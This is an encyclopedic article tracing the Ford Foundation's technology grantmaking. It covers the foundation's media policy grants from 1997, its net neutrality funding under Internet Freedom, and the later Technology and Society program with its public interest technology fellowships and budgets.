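# The Ford Foundation's technology grantmaking: from Internet Freedom to Technology and Society

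## Media policy and internet rights at Ford before 2015

The Ford Foundation is a private American grantmaker based in New York, with ten offices abroad and an endowment of about $18 billion. It describes itself as a social justice foundation and currently funds more than 2,300 organizations. Since the late 1990s it has given a small part of its money to groups that try to influence the rules for broadcasting, telephone networks and the internet. Its later technology program grew out of those grants.

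Edsel Ford, son of the carmaker Henry Ford, started the foundation in 1936 with $25,000. Edsel died in 1943 and Henry in 1947, and their bequests made it the largest foundation in the world, according to Lake (2026) in *The $18 billion Ford Foundation is getting its biggest overhaul since 2015*. Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, then steered it away from the family business. It took on trustees from outside the family, moved to New York in 1953 and eventually sold its stake in the car company. Ford Motor Company now runs a separate charity out of its own earnings and has no part in the foundation. Grantees usually call the foundation Ford.

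### How the foundation gives money

Ford funds its work from its investments and does not raise money from the public. US tax law requires it to pay out roughly 5 percent of the investments' value each year. According to *Justice Reimagined*, Ford's annual report for 2011, the trustees choose the subjects and regions and approve the budget. They leave the approval of individual grants, about 1,400 a year at the time, to the president and senior staff.

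The Ford Foundation makes grants through program areas, which are standing divisions with their own staff, budgets and goals. Program officers in these areas look for opportunities, draw up strategies and recommend proposals for funding, according to the foundation's *2007 Annual Report* (2007). Media policy was a very small field, and in a small field a single program officer can have a large say in which organizations grow.

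Most grants pay for either a specific project or general operating support. In September 2008, for example, Ford approved a $100,000 project grant for Third World Newsreel, a media organization, to train young filmmakers of color and produce a series of films about discrimination within a year. An organization can spend general operating support on any of its work, including rent, salaries or a campaign nobody foresaw when the grant began. Policy groups have good reason to want general support, since regulators' timetables rarely fit a project plan.

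### A portfolio for media policy, 1997 to 2007

Ford supported internet groups abroad before it had a media policy portfolio in the United States. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) is an international network of organizations that work for internet access and rights. Ford helped pay for its council meeting in South Africa in 1997 and supported its programs from that year until 2002. On its page *Ford Foundation*, APC says it is particularly grateful for the support in those years because donors were moving "overwhelmingly" from institutional support to project support. Ford's later grants to APC partly followed that shift. They include a 2003 grant for advocacy on communication rights and several for named research projects, though Ford also gave core support to one of the network's programs from 2006 to 2008.

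The American side began with Gigi Sohn, an advocate from the Media Access Project, a small Washington organization that argued for the public's interest in broadcasting. In October 1997, President Clinton appointed her to a committee on the public duties of digital television stations, according to *Gigi Sohn*, a biography from the Washington technology think tank ITIF. She joined Ford in 1999. Georgetown Law lists her title there as Project Specialist in the Media, Arts and Culture unit, so she was not a program officer in charge of an established portfolio.

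Until then Ford had funded media advocacy only occasionally, from its general media fund. According to Wetmachine's *Tribute to Becky Lentz*, a 2007 blog post, Sohn spent two years persuading the foundation to set money aside for it permanently. The post's author writes as an ally and Sohn's departure created the opening through which the author joined the Media Access Project, but the sequence of events fits the biographies. Sohn left in 2001 to co-found Public Knowledge, a Washington group that works on communications and copyright policy, and much later advised the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission on net neutrality.

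Ford then appointed Becky Lentz as its first full-time program officer for media policy and technology, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Becky Lentz, PhD*. Lentz came from academia and had no background in advocacy. When she arrived, the field consisted of a few groups that lobbied in Washington against further media mergers and had little following elsewhere. According to Wetmachine, she wanted a movement with members outside the capital, research from universities and money from other foundations, and she pressed grantees to follow that plan when many would have preferred to spend their grants on the next emergency.

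Some of the grants and meetings from those years show how Ford carried out the plan. SourceWatch's *Ford Foundation/Projects supported by the Ford Foundation*, a wiki list of media grants from 2005, includes $600,000 to Consumers Union for HearUsNow.org, a resource center and website that served groups working on electronic media policy. Mosier notes in *The Culture of Media* that Ford also hosted three briefings on the subject for other funders in the first three months of 2005.

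The movement had its first big fight before then. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications in the United States, planned to let one company's television stations reach 45 percent of the national audience instead of 35, and to loosen the limits on local ownership. More than two million people contacted the commission that year. The FCC adopted the plan by three votes to two, but Congress and the courts blocked much of it. The old local rules survived and the national cap ended at 39 percent, according to *Plugging-in the Public Interest* (2007), an article in the Ford Foundation's own magazine.

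It is hard to say how much Ford's grants contributed to this. The foundation had an interest in presenting the story as a success for the field it funded. Wetmachine admires Lentz but gives much of the credit to anger on the left over coverage of the approaching Iraq war, anger on the right over indecent programming, and an FCC chairman who dismissed both. By that account, the grants mattered most afterwards, when they helped turn the protest into organizations that could last.

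Media policy received a small share of Ford's giving, and sources differ on the total. Lentz's grants came to $20 million according to Wetmachine, and more than $32 million according to her University of Texas at Austin biography. The Ford Foundation counted more than $30 million to over 100 grantees since 1998, three years before she arrived. By Ford's figure, media policy received roughly $3 million a year, about half of one percent of the $582 million the whole foundation approved in 2008.

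### Why internet rules became a media funder's business

Ford had funded public television, public radio and documentary films for decades. According to Wetmachine, Sohn's case for a policy portfolio began with this work. A film about a neglected community does little good if nobody can see it, and access depends on who controls the channels, so a funder that cares about content has a stake in the rules of distribution.

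The removal of the national limit on radio station ownership in 1996 allowed Clear Channel Communications, which had owned 43 stations in 1995, to expand to more than 1,200 by 2007. Supporters of deregulation argued that the internet was vast enough to supply all the variety a democracy could want. In *Plugging-in the Public Interest*, the Ford Foundation countered that big media companies already owned most of the largest information sites. Another reason for doubt was that online traffic ran over lines owned by telephone and cable companies, some of which also sold programming.

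Net neutrality is the rule that internet providers must treat all lawful traffic alike and may not sell faster delivery. Time Warner, for instance, sold both internet connections and entertainment in 2007. Without the rule, it could have sent its own videos to subscribers quickly and a competitor's slowly, or charged the competitor for equal speed. A film studio could pay such a fee, but a nonprofit with a documentary on its website probably could not.

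Internet providers argued that they should be able to charge the companies responsible for the most load on their networks. They had spent billions of dollars on faster lines, and video puts far more load on a network than email does. In 2006 they backed a bill in Congress to end net neutrality. The coalition from the 2003 ownership fight reassembled to oppose it, this time with support from Google and Microsoft, and more than a million people wrote or called. The bill stalled, as did two others that would have strengthened the neutrality rule. When Ford's article appeared, the FCC was still enforcing neutrality, on a basis the foundation considered weak.

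Digital rights are broader than net neutrality. They include civil and human rights, such as privacy and free expression, as they apply online, and governments as well as companies can infringe them. From 2008 to 2011, for example, a Ford grant to APC supported EROTICS, a research project in Brazil, India, Lebanon, South Africa and the United States on how internet regulation affects people's sexual rights. The researchers found that people used the internet for sex education, health information and help against discrimination. A filter meant to block pornography may also block a page about contraception, leaving a teenager who cannot ask at home without that information. Net neutrality would not prevent this if the law required the blocking.

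### Jenny Toomey and the Ubiñas structure, 2008 to 2014

Lentz's term ended in 2007. Ford chose Jenny Toomey to succeed her. Toomey was a musician who had co-founded the independent label Simple Machines and released about 70 records on it. She entered policy work by organizing musicians behind an FCC plan to license low-power community radio stations. In 2000 she founded the Future of Music Coalition, which represented musicians in disputes over digital technology. As its director she testified before Congress, the FCC and the Copyright Office, according to her biography at New America, a Washington think tank. Wetmachine's *Jenny Toomey Takes Over At Ford to Replace Becky Lentz* welcomed the choice because she could both organize in the field and argue policy details in Washington, a combination the earlier movement had mostly lacked.

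*Ford Foundation hires Toomey* (2007), a December post on the arts blog Createquity, cites the coalition's newsletter in reporting that Ford had hired Toomey as program officer for Media and Cultural Policy. New America dates her joining the foundation to 2008, so Ford hired her in 2007 and she started work the next year.

She arrived while the foundation was reorganizing. Luis Ubiñas, its new president, had begun a review of all its programs in January 2008. The foundation published the result, a list of eight issues with several lines of work each, as *A New Generation of Social Change* (2009). One issue, Freedom of Expression, covered arts spaces, public service media, religion in public life, and a line called "Media rights and access." The aims of that line included high-speed internet and wireless connections for all and strong privacy protections.

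The change also affected program officers. Lentz had run a portfolio largely according to her own ideas, but under Ubiñas officers worked in teams, and a director for each issue guided strategy and managed the grant budget. Full implementation began in October 2009. Ford expected each regional office to choose four to six lines, and its *Working with Visionaries on the Frontlines of Social Change Worldwide* (2008) lists the choices of three offices. Eastern Africa and the office for India, Nepal and Sri Lanka picked public service media, China picked no media work, and none of the three picked media rights and access, which suggests that media rights had limited appeal abroad.

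The foundation's emphasis in the United States moved quickly from broadcasting to broadband. Its *2010 Annual Report* (2010) compared affordable high-speed internet to clean water, highways and the electrical grid, and cited figures that put average advertised download speeds in the United States at about a sixth of Sweden's. The report blamed weak competition for poor service in rural and working-class communities and pointed to fiber networks in Louisiana and Tennessee as local solutions. The foundation's grants supported research on internet policy, efforts to bring minority communities and small businesses into the debate, and groups defending privacy and consumer rights. The report described what was at stake as "Internet rights", and its account of this work did not mention ownership of television stations, which had been a major cause in 2003.

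How much Ford spent on this is uncertain. Its annual reports give totals for Freedom of Expression as a whole:

| Fiscal year | Freedom of Expression | All grants and program investments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $59.4 million | $525.9 million | 11% |
| 2011 | $60.0 million | $450.2 million | 13% |
| 2012 | $69.3 million | $525.9 million | 13% |

In its report for the last of these years, the Ford Foundation (2012) listed six initiatives under Freedom of Expression, including media rights and access, documentary film and arts spaces, but did not give the spending on each. The totals are therefore only an upper limit on spending for the internet work. Even that limit is uncertain, because when the Ford Foundation (2011) appointed the television executive Jonathan Barzilay to direct Freedom of Expression, it put the program's annual portfolio at $40 million, about $20 million less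 than it reported spending under that name in the same fiscal year. JustFilms, a documentary program with $50 million over five years, could explain at most half the difference.

The reports show that this work sat low in the foundation's structure. By 2010 the foundation had three program areas. One of them, Education, Creativity and Free Expression, was led by vice president Darren Walker. It included an issue called Freedom of Expression, and media rights and access was one initiative within that issue. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, joined the board of trustees in 2011, but he sat on the committee for Democracy, Rights and Justice, and other trustees oversaw the internet grants.

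Toomey's job titles reflected the shift from media policy to internet rights. She became a senior program officer managing the US Media Rights and Access program, according to RSA Conference's *Jenny Toomey*, and New America also lists her as senior program officer for Internet Rights. Neither biography dates the change. In 2014 Lori McGlinchey joined Ford from the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's grantmaking network, where she had run funding for US media and internet policy, according to the Ford Foundation's *Lori McGlinchey*. Walker had by then succeeded Ubiñas as president, and in 2015 he made the internet work a separate program area.

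## Internet Freedom becomes a program area in 2015

Darren Walker became president of the Ford Foundation in 2013 and began a review of everything it funded. Ford raised the rank of its internet work during the review, and by 2014 Jenny Toomey was directing what it now called its Internet Rights Unit. Toomey wrote in *Our future's Internet strengthened today* that the unit was an official part of the foundation's human rights work and would take a global view for the first time. Until then, Ford's media policy officers had worked mainly on American rules. In 2015 Walker created the Internet Freedom program area as part of a plan to turn all of Ford's grantmaking toward inequality.

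### From 35 initiatives to 15 lines of work

In a September 2014 letter, Walker asked readers to tell him the truth about the foundation, and he received more than 2,000 emails in reply. Some complained that Ford was slow and hierarchical, others that it spread its money across too many subjects. Most were about the form of Ford's grants. Ford mainly funded projects, which pushed organizations toward short-term results.

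Walker answered in June 2015 with a second letter, published by the Ford Foundation, that presented a plan called FordForward. All of Ford's grants would now address inequality, and Ford would make them in six program areas, including Internet Freedom. Walker defined inequality broadly, so Ford would consider access to technology and the arts as well as wealth, race and gender, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Ford Shifts Grant Making to Focus Entirely on Inequality* (2015).

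The details followed on November 9. Walker replaced Ford's 35 initiatives with 15 lines of work under seven headings: Civic Engagement and Government; Creativity and Free Expression; Equitable Development; Gender, Racial and Ethnic Justice; Inclusive Economies; Internet Freedom; and Youth Opportunity and Learning. Equitable Development had been added since June. Ford had averaged more than 4,000 active grants in recent years, and Walker expected to reduce that number by up to 20 percent within two years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Ford Foundation Spells Out Cuts to Make Way for Its Shift* (2015) put the reduction at about 800 grants, which is roughly the full 20 percent.

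To decide what to drop, Ford asked how central each subject was to inequality, how much progress grantees had made and whether other donors were paying for the same work. It withdrew from microfinance, from cash transfers in Latin America and from LGBT rights in the United States, on which it had spent $67 million in ten years. It also ended its funding for arts spaces and religion in public life, both once grouped with media rights under Freedom of Expression. But it raised its internet work from an initiative inside a larger program to a program area with its own director.

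Walker also set aside $1 billion over five years for BUILD, a program of long, flexible grants to selected organizations, and doubled the overhead Ford allowed on project grants to 20 percent. New grantmaking began in January 2016, according to a Ford question-and-answer page. That May, Ford approved a two-year, $950,000 BUILD grant to New America for Ranking Digital Rights, an initiative on privacy and free expression online, and for the core costs of New America's Open Technology Institute.

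Both of Walker's 2015 announcements used the name Internet Freedom. The name Technology and Society came later and was not introduced by the restructuring. The plan replaced the name "Internet Rights", which Ford still used for Toomey's work in the summer of 2015. A year later, *Open Web Fellows*, a report from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, listed her as Director of Internet Freedom.

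### Why a plan about inequality included the internet

Before choosing the program areas, Walker asked each of Ford's 11 offices what caused inequality in its region. The answers were similar enough for Ford to name five drivers:

- stories and beliefs in a culture that undermine fairness and inclusion
- unequal access to government decisions and resources
- lasting discrimination against women and against racial, ethnic and caste minorities
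- economic rules that magnify unequal opportunity
- failure to invest in public goods such as education, or to protect them

Walker wrote in his letter that the program areas reflected these drivers, but he did not say which area reflected which driver. He and Toomey made the case for the internet elsewhere, in articles and speeches from 2014 and 2015.

Internet Freedom was partly about access. Toomey wrote in 2014 that people may disagree about whether a connection is itself a right, but without one they cannot fully use their rights to speak, learn and take part in society. On this view, broadband is a public good that governments have neglected, and people without it have less say in government. Walker extended the point to poorer countries. In *Philanthropies And Expression*, a 2015 interview in Intellectual Property Watch, he said he feared that the internet would reinforce the old divide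 between North and South unless people in the South had a voice in governing it.

In *Internet rights are civil rights*, Walker drew on civil rights history to discuss control of the networks. He recalled that during a television interview with Thurgood Marshall about school segregation, viewers in Jackson, Mississippi, saw only the words "Cable Difficulty". He contrasted this with the protests after the police killings of Michael Brown and Eric Garner, when the police kept news helicopters away but people on the street filmed with their phones and posted the videos. The Jackson blackout is good evidence that whoever controls distribution can hide an injustice. Walker's warning about the internet was hypothetical, as he asked readers to imagine that someone had restricted the protest videos.

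The net neutrality debate was about money as well as control of the internet. In a joint article, the leaders of the Ford, Knight and Mozilla foundations asked whether the digital public square would be open to all, or open to people only "depending on their wealth". Inside Philanthropy's *Where Do Funders Stand as the Fight to "Save the Internet"* quoted the passage two years later.

Ford discussed surveillance as a threat to the people it wanted to help. Alicia Garza, a co-founder of Black Lives Matter, told a Ford audience in February 2015 that the open internet had let movements like hers emerge, but that others could also suppress them there. Walker warned the same audience about companies that collect and sell personal data. In *How do we get Internet policy right*, an article for *The Washington Post*, Steer and Toomey added that the internet can "entrench bias and concentrate power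 in the hands of a few".

As director of Internet Freedom, Toomey said the program aimed to see hard-won rights "upheld and strengthened in the digital space" and to give people who challenge inequality the tools and infrastructure to do it well. The second goal opened the program to groups that had never worked on internet policy. The Borgen Project, an anti-poverty group, listed "digital rights and access" among Ford's new lines of work.

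Zoltan Acs, an economist who studies philanthropy, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Ford's changes could be rhetoric without a clear idea of how the foundation would attack inequality. This concern applies to the internet program because almost any internet issue can be linked to at least one of the five drivers. The drivers were therefore little help in choosing between, for example, cheaper broadband and better encryption.

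### NetGain and the Open Web Fellows

Much of the work that Internet Freedom took over was already under way when Walker announced the name. On February 11, 2015, Ford hosted the launch of the NetGain Partnership, which it had formed with the Knight, MacArthur, Open Society and Mozilla foundations. In *Helping Launch the NetGain Challenge*, Zuckerman (2015), who directed the Center for Civic Media at MIT, described six months of preparation with Toomey, Walker and others.

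The five foundations together spent about $50 million a year on internet and technology issues. They wanted to coordinate that money better and promised further commitments, but did not announce a figure for new spending. They also signed six principles. The first was that the internet should be "open, secure, and equitable" and accessible and affordable for everyone, according to the Ford Foundation's *Leading foundations join together to launch initiative*. Others covered privacy, digital skills for young people and the foundations' own handling of data.

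The speakers at the launch focused on very different problems. New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, presented a plan to turn pay phones into free Wi-Fi hot spots and connect 400,000 residents of public housing. Sunil Abraham of India's Centre for Internet and Society described villages with four or five hours of electricity a day, where people depend on mobile phones to get online. The Ford Foundation's *At NetGain, working together for an open Internet* recounts that the filmmaker Laura Poitras thanked the makers of Tor, the free software she had used to communicate securely with Edward Snowden.

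By then, Ford and Mozilla had started a fellowship to place technologists in advocacy groups. In the Ford Foundation's *Launching the Ford-Mozilla Open Web Fellows program* (2014), Walker and Mozilla's Mark Surman named five hosts: the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International, Free Press, the Open Technology Institute and Public Knowledge. The Association for Progressive Communications later became the sixth host.

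The program received 553 applications from 87 countries for six places. Mozilla's staff narrowed them to 80, the hosts picked 25 of those, and interviews determined the final six. Each fellow received $60,000 for ten months, plus supplements for housing, health insurance and childcare. Mozilla admitted that this could not match a technology company's salary.

Paola Villarreal, a self-taught programmer from Mexico, went to the ACLU of Massachusetts, where she analyzed Boston police data for signs of discrimination in street stops and drug enforcement. Tim Sammut, a network security engineer, worked at Amnesty on a guide to help human rights researchers choose safe ways to communicate in dangerous places. Tennyson Holloway, at Public Knowledge, built a service that texted people whenever their legislators voted on a bill.

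Mozilla's review of the first year also found friction between fellows, who wanted to build quickly, and their hosts, who planned slowly. Organizations new to working with technologists often expected something different from what the fellow had in mind. In the second year, the program brought the hosts together for two days before the fellows arrived and asked each host and fellow to agree on what success would look like, according to the Ford Foundation's *Announcing the 2016 Ford-Mozilla Open Web Fellows*.

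The choice of hosts also fell short of one of Ford's aims. *Preface* (Byrd and Rankin, 2021), part of an evaluation of Mozilla's fellowships, quotes staff who recalled that Ford wanted groups with no connection to technology to see net neutrality as part of their own mission. Four of the first six hosts already specialized in internet or media policy. The second class of eight came closer by including the racial justice group ColorOfChange, but most of its hosts still worked on digital issues.

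Ford also hired its own technical staff. Michael Brennan, who has a doctorate in computer science and had been a technologist in the Federal Trade Commission's privacy division, joined in 2015. He later managed grants for technical work on the open internet and helped run a technology fellowship at the foundation, according to the Ford Foundation's *Michael Brennan*.

### The net neutrality campaign

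Ford's best-known internet campaign began in January 2014, when a federal appeals court threw out the net neutrality rules that the FCC had adopted in 2010. The FCC could replace them under Section 706 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which left internet providers under light regulation but would support only weak rules. Alternatively, it could reclassify the providers as common carriers under Title II of the Communications Act. Common carriers, such as telephone companies, must carry everyone's traffic on equal terms. Tom Wheeler, the FCC's chairman, at first preferred Section 706.

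*Funding Net Neutrality Advocacy* (Lentz, 2016) gives the most detailed account of the money behind the campaign for Title II. Becky Lentz, who had run Ford's media policy grants until 2007, interviewed her former colleague Helen Brunner, the founder of the Media Democracy Fund. The fund pooled money from several foundations, including long-term contributors Ford and Open Society, and granted it out through one joint process. Brunner estimated that the fund had put about $5 million into net neutrality since the court's decision, but did not say how much of that came from Ford.

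Brunner organized the campaign into clusters, including lawyers, online organizers, civil rights groups, academics and internet businesses, and held a weekly meeting to share plans. The fund hired writers to draft FCC comments for groups that had no lawyers. It also paid groups new to the subject, such as 18 Million Rising, which organizes Asian American communities online. The Washington groups initially told Brunner they did not need coordinating and had already sat through too many meetings called by Ford and the other main funders.

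Mozilla, Ford's partner in the fellowship and in NetGain, lobbied for a compromise that combined the two legal options, and Brunner recalled that most of the groups in the coalition were ready to accept it. She pressed them to hold out for Title II, though she knew that funders were not supposed to do this. The FCC adopted Title II on February 26, 2015, after President Obama backed it and the commission received about four million comments.

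Conservative critics thought foundations had bought the result. The day before the vote, the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog group, published NewsBusters' *Soros, Ford Foundations ‘Lavish’ $196 Million to Push Internet Regulations* (2015), and Bedard's *Soros, Ford Foundation shovel $196 million to ‘net neutrality’ groups* repeated the figure in the *Washington Examiner*. The total covers 2000 to 2013, and about $114 million came from Ford. But it includes grants to supporters of net neutrality regardless of what the grants were for. General gifts to Harvard and Columbia make up $31 million of Ford's part, and another $18 million went to the ACLU and the Center for American Progress, which both work on many other issues.

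Ford estimated that it gave about $4 million a year for ten years, or $40 million in total, to organizations working on net neutrality. That figure is probably closer to the truth, although Ford did not list the grants it counted. Ford also said that internet providers spent tens of millions of dollars a year opposing net neutrality.

The critics also objected to personal ties. Gigi Sohn, now counselor to Wheeler, had worked at Ford and then at Public Knowledge, a Ford grantee, but she had left Ford in 2001. A later NewsBusters article, *FCC Cites Groups Funded by Soros, Ford Foundations 206 Times*, counted references to such groups in the text of the rules. These citations are also weak evidence, because an agency has to discuss the comments it receives, and these groups had filed long, detailed ones.

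Ford replied that the public had made the difference. Eighty percent of Americans opposed paid fast lanes, according to the foundation's *Proud to support net neutrality*. Two weeks before the vote, however, Walker had told the NetGain audience that Wheeler's plan was the "direct consequence" of their efforts. The two explanations can both be true, since Harold Feld of Public Knowledge credited hundreds of lawyers and organizations with persuading four million people to speak up, and foundations paid many of them. Brunner's story supports the critics more than the spending totals do, because it describes a funder keeping the coalition to a demand that most of its members were about to drop. Nobody can say how the FCC would have voted without the grants, especially since the president was on the same side.

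Cable, telephone and wireless companies sued to overturn the rules. An appeals court in Washington upheld them by two votes to one on June 14, 2016 (Roberts, 2016, *Court Upholds FCC's Net Neutrality Rules in Major Victory for FCC*). In *A victory for net neutrality*, the Ford Foundation said it would turn next to making the internet more affordable.

The FCC repealed the net neutrality rules after Ajit Pai, who had opposed them as a commissioner, became chairman under President Trump. The repeal took effect in 2018. Opponents challenged it in court, and Fight for the Future, another Ford grantee, campaigned against it, according to the Capital Research Center, a conservative critic of foundations. The FCC, under a new chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, voted to restore net neutrality in April 2024. A court later ruled against that decision, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

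## The change to Technology and Society, and what the program spent

While the net neutrality rules were passing back and forth between the FCC and the courts, Ford changed the name of the program area that had supported them from Internet Freedom to Technology and Society. It also widened the program's focus from the internet to the harm that any digital technology can do to people who are already disadvantaged.

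Ford does not appear to have announced the new name, but the change came between 2016 and 2019, most likely before the summer of 2019. Toomey was still Director of Internet Freedom in 2016, when Mozilla reviewed the first year of the joint fellowship. LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people and organizations, has a copy of Ford's web page for Technology and Society. The newest post on it is from March 28, 2019, so the copy probably dates from that spring. The page also lists posts from 2018, but Ford could have moved those under the new heading later. Ford and Mozilla also launched a "Tech and Society" fellowship in 2019, as Mozilla's Hanan Elmasu recalled in a discussion transcribed on Hyperaudio.

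The Technology and Society program was previously called Internet Freedom, though the Ford Foundation credited Walker with establishing "new programs like Tech and Society" when he announced his departure. The program's staff page on the foundation's website kept "internet-freedom" in its address, and Toomey, McGlinchey and Brennan all worked in the program under both names.

### From an open network to fair technology

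Toomey's Internet Freedom team had tried to "preserve the open architecture of the internet" and to expand access, transparency, innovation and participation, according to New America. The team's typical opponent was an internet provider that wanted to charge for faster delivery.

The Ford Foundation's *Technology & Society*, a strategy and budget sheet from January 2021, starts from other harms: social media companies had enabled discriminatory advertising for housing, jobs and credit, and biased algorithms had led to more police in communities of color. Net neutrality would fix neither problem. A neutral network still delivers discriminatory ads, and the people an advertiser excludes never learn that the apartment was available. Software that predicts crime from past arrests can send officers back to the neighborhoods they already patrol most, where they then make more arrests.

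Ford kept its older goals of net neutrality and cheaper broadband, and estimated that nearly 43 percent of people in the United States lacked sufficient internet access at home. It added work on privacy rights, disinformation, competition among technology companies, and the upkeep of the shared code and standards that hospitals and banks depend on. The sheet also mentions facial recognition and artificial intelligence as technologies that need rules to protect people's rights.

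Ford began funding work on some of these problems well before it changed the program's name. In 2011 it founded the Civil Rights, Privacy and Technology Table, a group in which civil rights advocates and technologists plan campaigns together, according to *Shaping a Profession, Building a Community* (Knodel, Balakrishnan and Chambers, 2025). In 2014 the group published civil rights principles for the use of big data. Ford credits the group with Google's ban on targeted advertisements for predatory payday loans and with city and state bans on facial recognition, though this is a funder's account of its own grantees.

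### The comparison with public interest law

The largest addition was public interest technology, a field Ford promotes in which people with technical skills work for the public good. Walker and Anne-Marie Slaughter write in their *Afterword* to *Power to the Public* that in 2013 Ford was trying and failing to find technologists who could work with its grantees. Slaughter runs New America, which became one of Ford's main partners in the field. Ford took the problem to the other NetGain foundations, and in 2016 the five foundations put up $18 million to address it.

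Walker, who trained as a lawyer, compares the idea to public interest law. In *Public Interest Technology*, a Microsoft podcast episode, he said that public interest law did not exist as a field in the 1960s, but that law students now take clinics in it and firms do unpaid work for people who cannot afford a lawyer. He thinks engineers today are in the position lawyers were in then. Their training gives them great influence but prepares them for jobs at Google or Apple, much as law schools once prepared students for corporate practice. If universities taught the public side of the work, and nonprofits and government agencies offered jobs, graduates would have another career option.

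Walker's history is a little too simple. Freedman Consulting's *Here to There* (2018) points out that legal aid societies date from the late 1800s, and that the ACLU and the NAACP's legal defense fund were at work long before Ford took an interest. But Ford did much to expand the field from the late 1960s. It founded the Mexican American Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the Native American Rights Fund, and it funded law school clinics and studies of how public interest firms could support themselves. Its pilot legal aid programs became a model for the federal Legal Services Program. The number of public interest law centers grew from about 92 at the time of the Ford-funded studies to more than 1,000 by 2000. Freedman Consulting wrote the memo for Ford, but the memo cites law professors at Harvard and Berkeley who called Ford's support the "catalyst" for legal aid clinics.

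The memo acknowledges three limits to the comparison with public interest law. People generally know what a lawyer is, partly because the job requires a degree, but no standard test or association defines a technologist. A programmer can also have a full career without dealing with government, which lawyers do routinely. Finally, Ford had been able to build on existing public interest law organizations. Technology had very few, such as Code for America, and Freedman Consulting doubted that independent organizations were the right model.

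In The Hill's *Public interest technology must be for everyone*, Anne Washington, who teaches data policy at New York University, compared some civic technology projects to a defense lawyer who appears in court for a single day. She wrote that the programmers build a demonstration and leave, when they should stay to revise and repair it. Slaughter and Walker, who call their own analogy imperfect, suggested a global body to license public interest technologists, with hours of service among the requirements.

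### What the grants bought

The Ford Foundation says it has committed more than $100 million to public interest technology since 2016. Part of this went to fellowships. Ford gave Mozilla $3.39 million in 2015 for the Open Web Fellows and another $1.5 million in 2018, according to Inside Philanthropy's *A Force for Good*. The "Tech and Society" fellowship that followed placed technologists with civil society groups in several parts of the world.

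Paola Villarreal was one of the first fellows. Her work with lawyers at the ACLU of Massachusetts led to the largest single dismissal of wrongful convictions in US history, according to a Ford-sponsored series in the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

Ford also began hiring fellows to work at the foundation itself in the fall of 2016. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide, the program recruited three people a year for two-year terms and placed them in Ford's grantmaking teams, including teams that did not focus on technology. One fellow was Matt Mitchell, the founder of the digital security group CryptoHarlem, who is also listed on the Technology and Society staff as senior cybersecurity program manager.

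In March 2019 Ford, New America and the Hewlett Foundation launched the Public Interest Technology University Network with 21 members, including Harvard, Howard University and Miami Dade College. The members promised to develop courses, hire teachers, set up clinics and internships, and help graduates whose debt makes it difficult to take a lower-paid public job, according to the Ford Foundation's *Higher education, philanthropy and public policy sectors unite in new push*. That October the network announced more than $3.1 million in grants. Arizona State University created a master's degree in public interest technology, and Miami Dade and the College of Staten Island worked on a route into the field for high school students of color. By 2024 the network had at least 63 members.

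Ford also wanted nonprofits to have their own technical staff, but progress on this is harder to judge. Some organizations expect their one technologist to do everything from office IT support to writing software. Others ask their technologist for expert answers but leave them out of policy decisions. Knodel and colleagues describe both problems in a study they carried out at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group that had to redesign its own chief technology officer's job in 2020. They worry that technologists in advocacy groups have received too little attention while funders concentrated on the supply of graduates. A larger supply does little for a nonprofit that cannot afford a technologist's salary or does not know what work to give one.

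### Better services or more power

Micah Sifry, who helped build the civic technology movement from 2004, made the main objection to the idea in *A Hack That Works Right Now*, his review of *Power to the Public* in The Connector. Most of the book's examples concern government services. In Michigan, for instance, designers shortened a 42-page benefits form with 1,204 questions by 80 percent. Sifry welcomed such improvements but argued that foundations had taken up the part of the movement least threatening to people in power. A shorter form does not change who decides how generous the benefits are. When he wrote, New America's public interest technology program had about $7.2 million in active funding, including $2.7 million from Ford.

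Better services are valuable in themselves. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *More Technology Experts Are Needed for Government and Nonprofit Jobs* (2022), Toomey gave the example of the federal website for free Covid-19 tests, which 18 people built in three weeks and which had 68 million visits in its first week. But Ford answers criticism like Sifry's by saying that the field covers much more than services. The series in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* tells technologists to ask "good for who?" whenever someone offers technology for good. Ford counts activists, artists and members of affected communities as technologists, and accepts that some technologies should perhaps not exist.

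Sifry conceded part of this. He named Mitchell and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, as people in the field who use technical knowledge to challenge companies and governments. Mitchell was a Ford fellow at the time, so Ford was paying for both kinds of work, though its published totals do not show how much went to each.

If lawyers, artists and organizers can all be public interest technologists, as the wide definition allows, Ford will struggle to show that its grants have produced more of them. New America's *Mapping the Public Interest Technology Landscape* (2017) describes the field as something funders "want to bring into being," and almost nobody working in it used the name. Knodel and colleagues describe a perception that the label stood for a top-down framework, "predominantly white, male, D.C.-focused, and funder-driven." In 2024 Washington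 and Joanne Cheung were still asking technologists to clarify what the public interest is and to be open about conflicts of interest, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards Defining Public Interest Technology* (2024).

### From Toomey to McGlinchey

After leading Internet Freedom, Toomey became international program director for Technology and Society. The Chronicle of Philanthropy still gave her that title in April 2022. By October she was director of Ford's Catalyst Fund, a $50 million, three-year fund for public interest technology, according to Government Technology's *What Can Gov Tech Gain from Philanthropic Funding?*. The fund's three years were almost over by then, so she may well have worked on it before becoming its director.

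Lori McGlinchey was a senior program officer working on broadband, surveillance and discriminatory data practices before she became director of Technology and Society. The Ford Foundation gives no date for the promotion. She is responsible for both the American and the international work, which suggests that she took on both after Toomey gave up the international post in 2022. McGlinchey was still director in May 2026, according to Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $18 Million, One Open Call*.

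### The budget in January 2021

The January 2021 sheet has the most complete figures for the program's money. Ford reported 118 grantees and these sums:

| Item | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $14 million | One year |
| International | $7 million | Not stated |
| BUILD, for 27 grantees | $38 million | Not stated |
| Catalyst Fund | $50 million | 2020 to 2022 |

These amounts cover different periods, so their $109 million total is not meaningful. The Catalyst Fund's $50 million had to last three years, which comes to nearly $17 million a year, more than the program's regular annual budget of $14 million. BUILD grants also run for several years. They averaged about $1.4 million for each of the 27 organizations, and if all of them ran for five years, they would have cost a total of $7.6 million a year. It is unclear whether the annual budget already includes some of the BUILD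 money.

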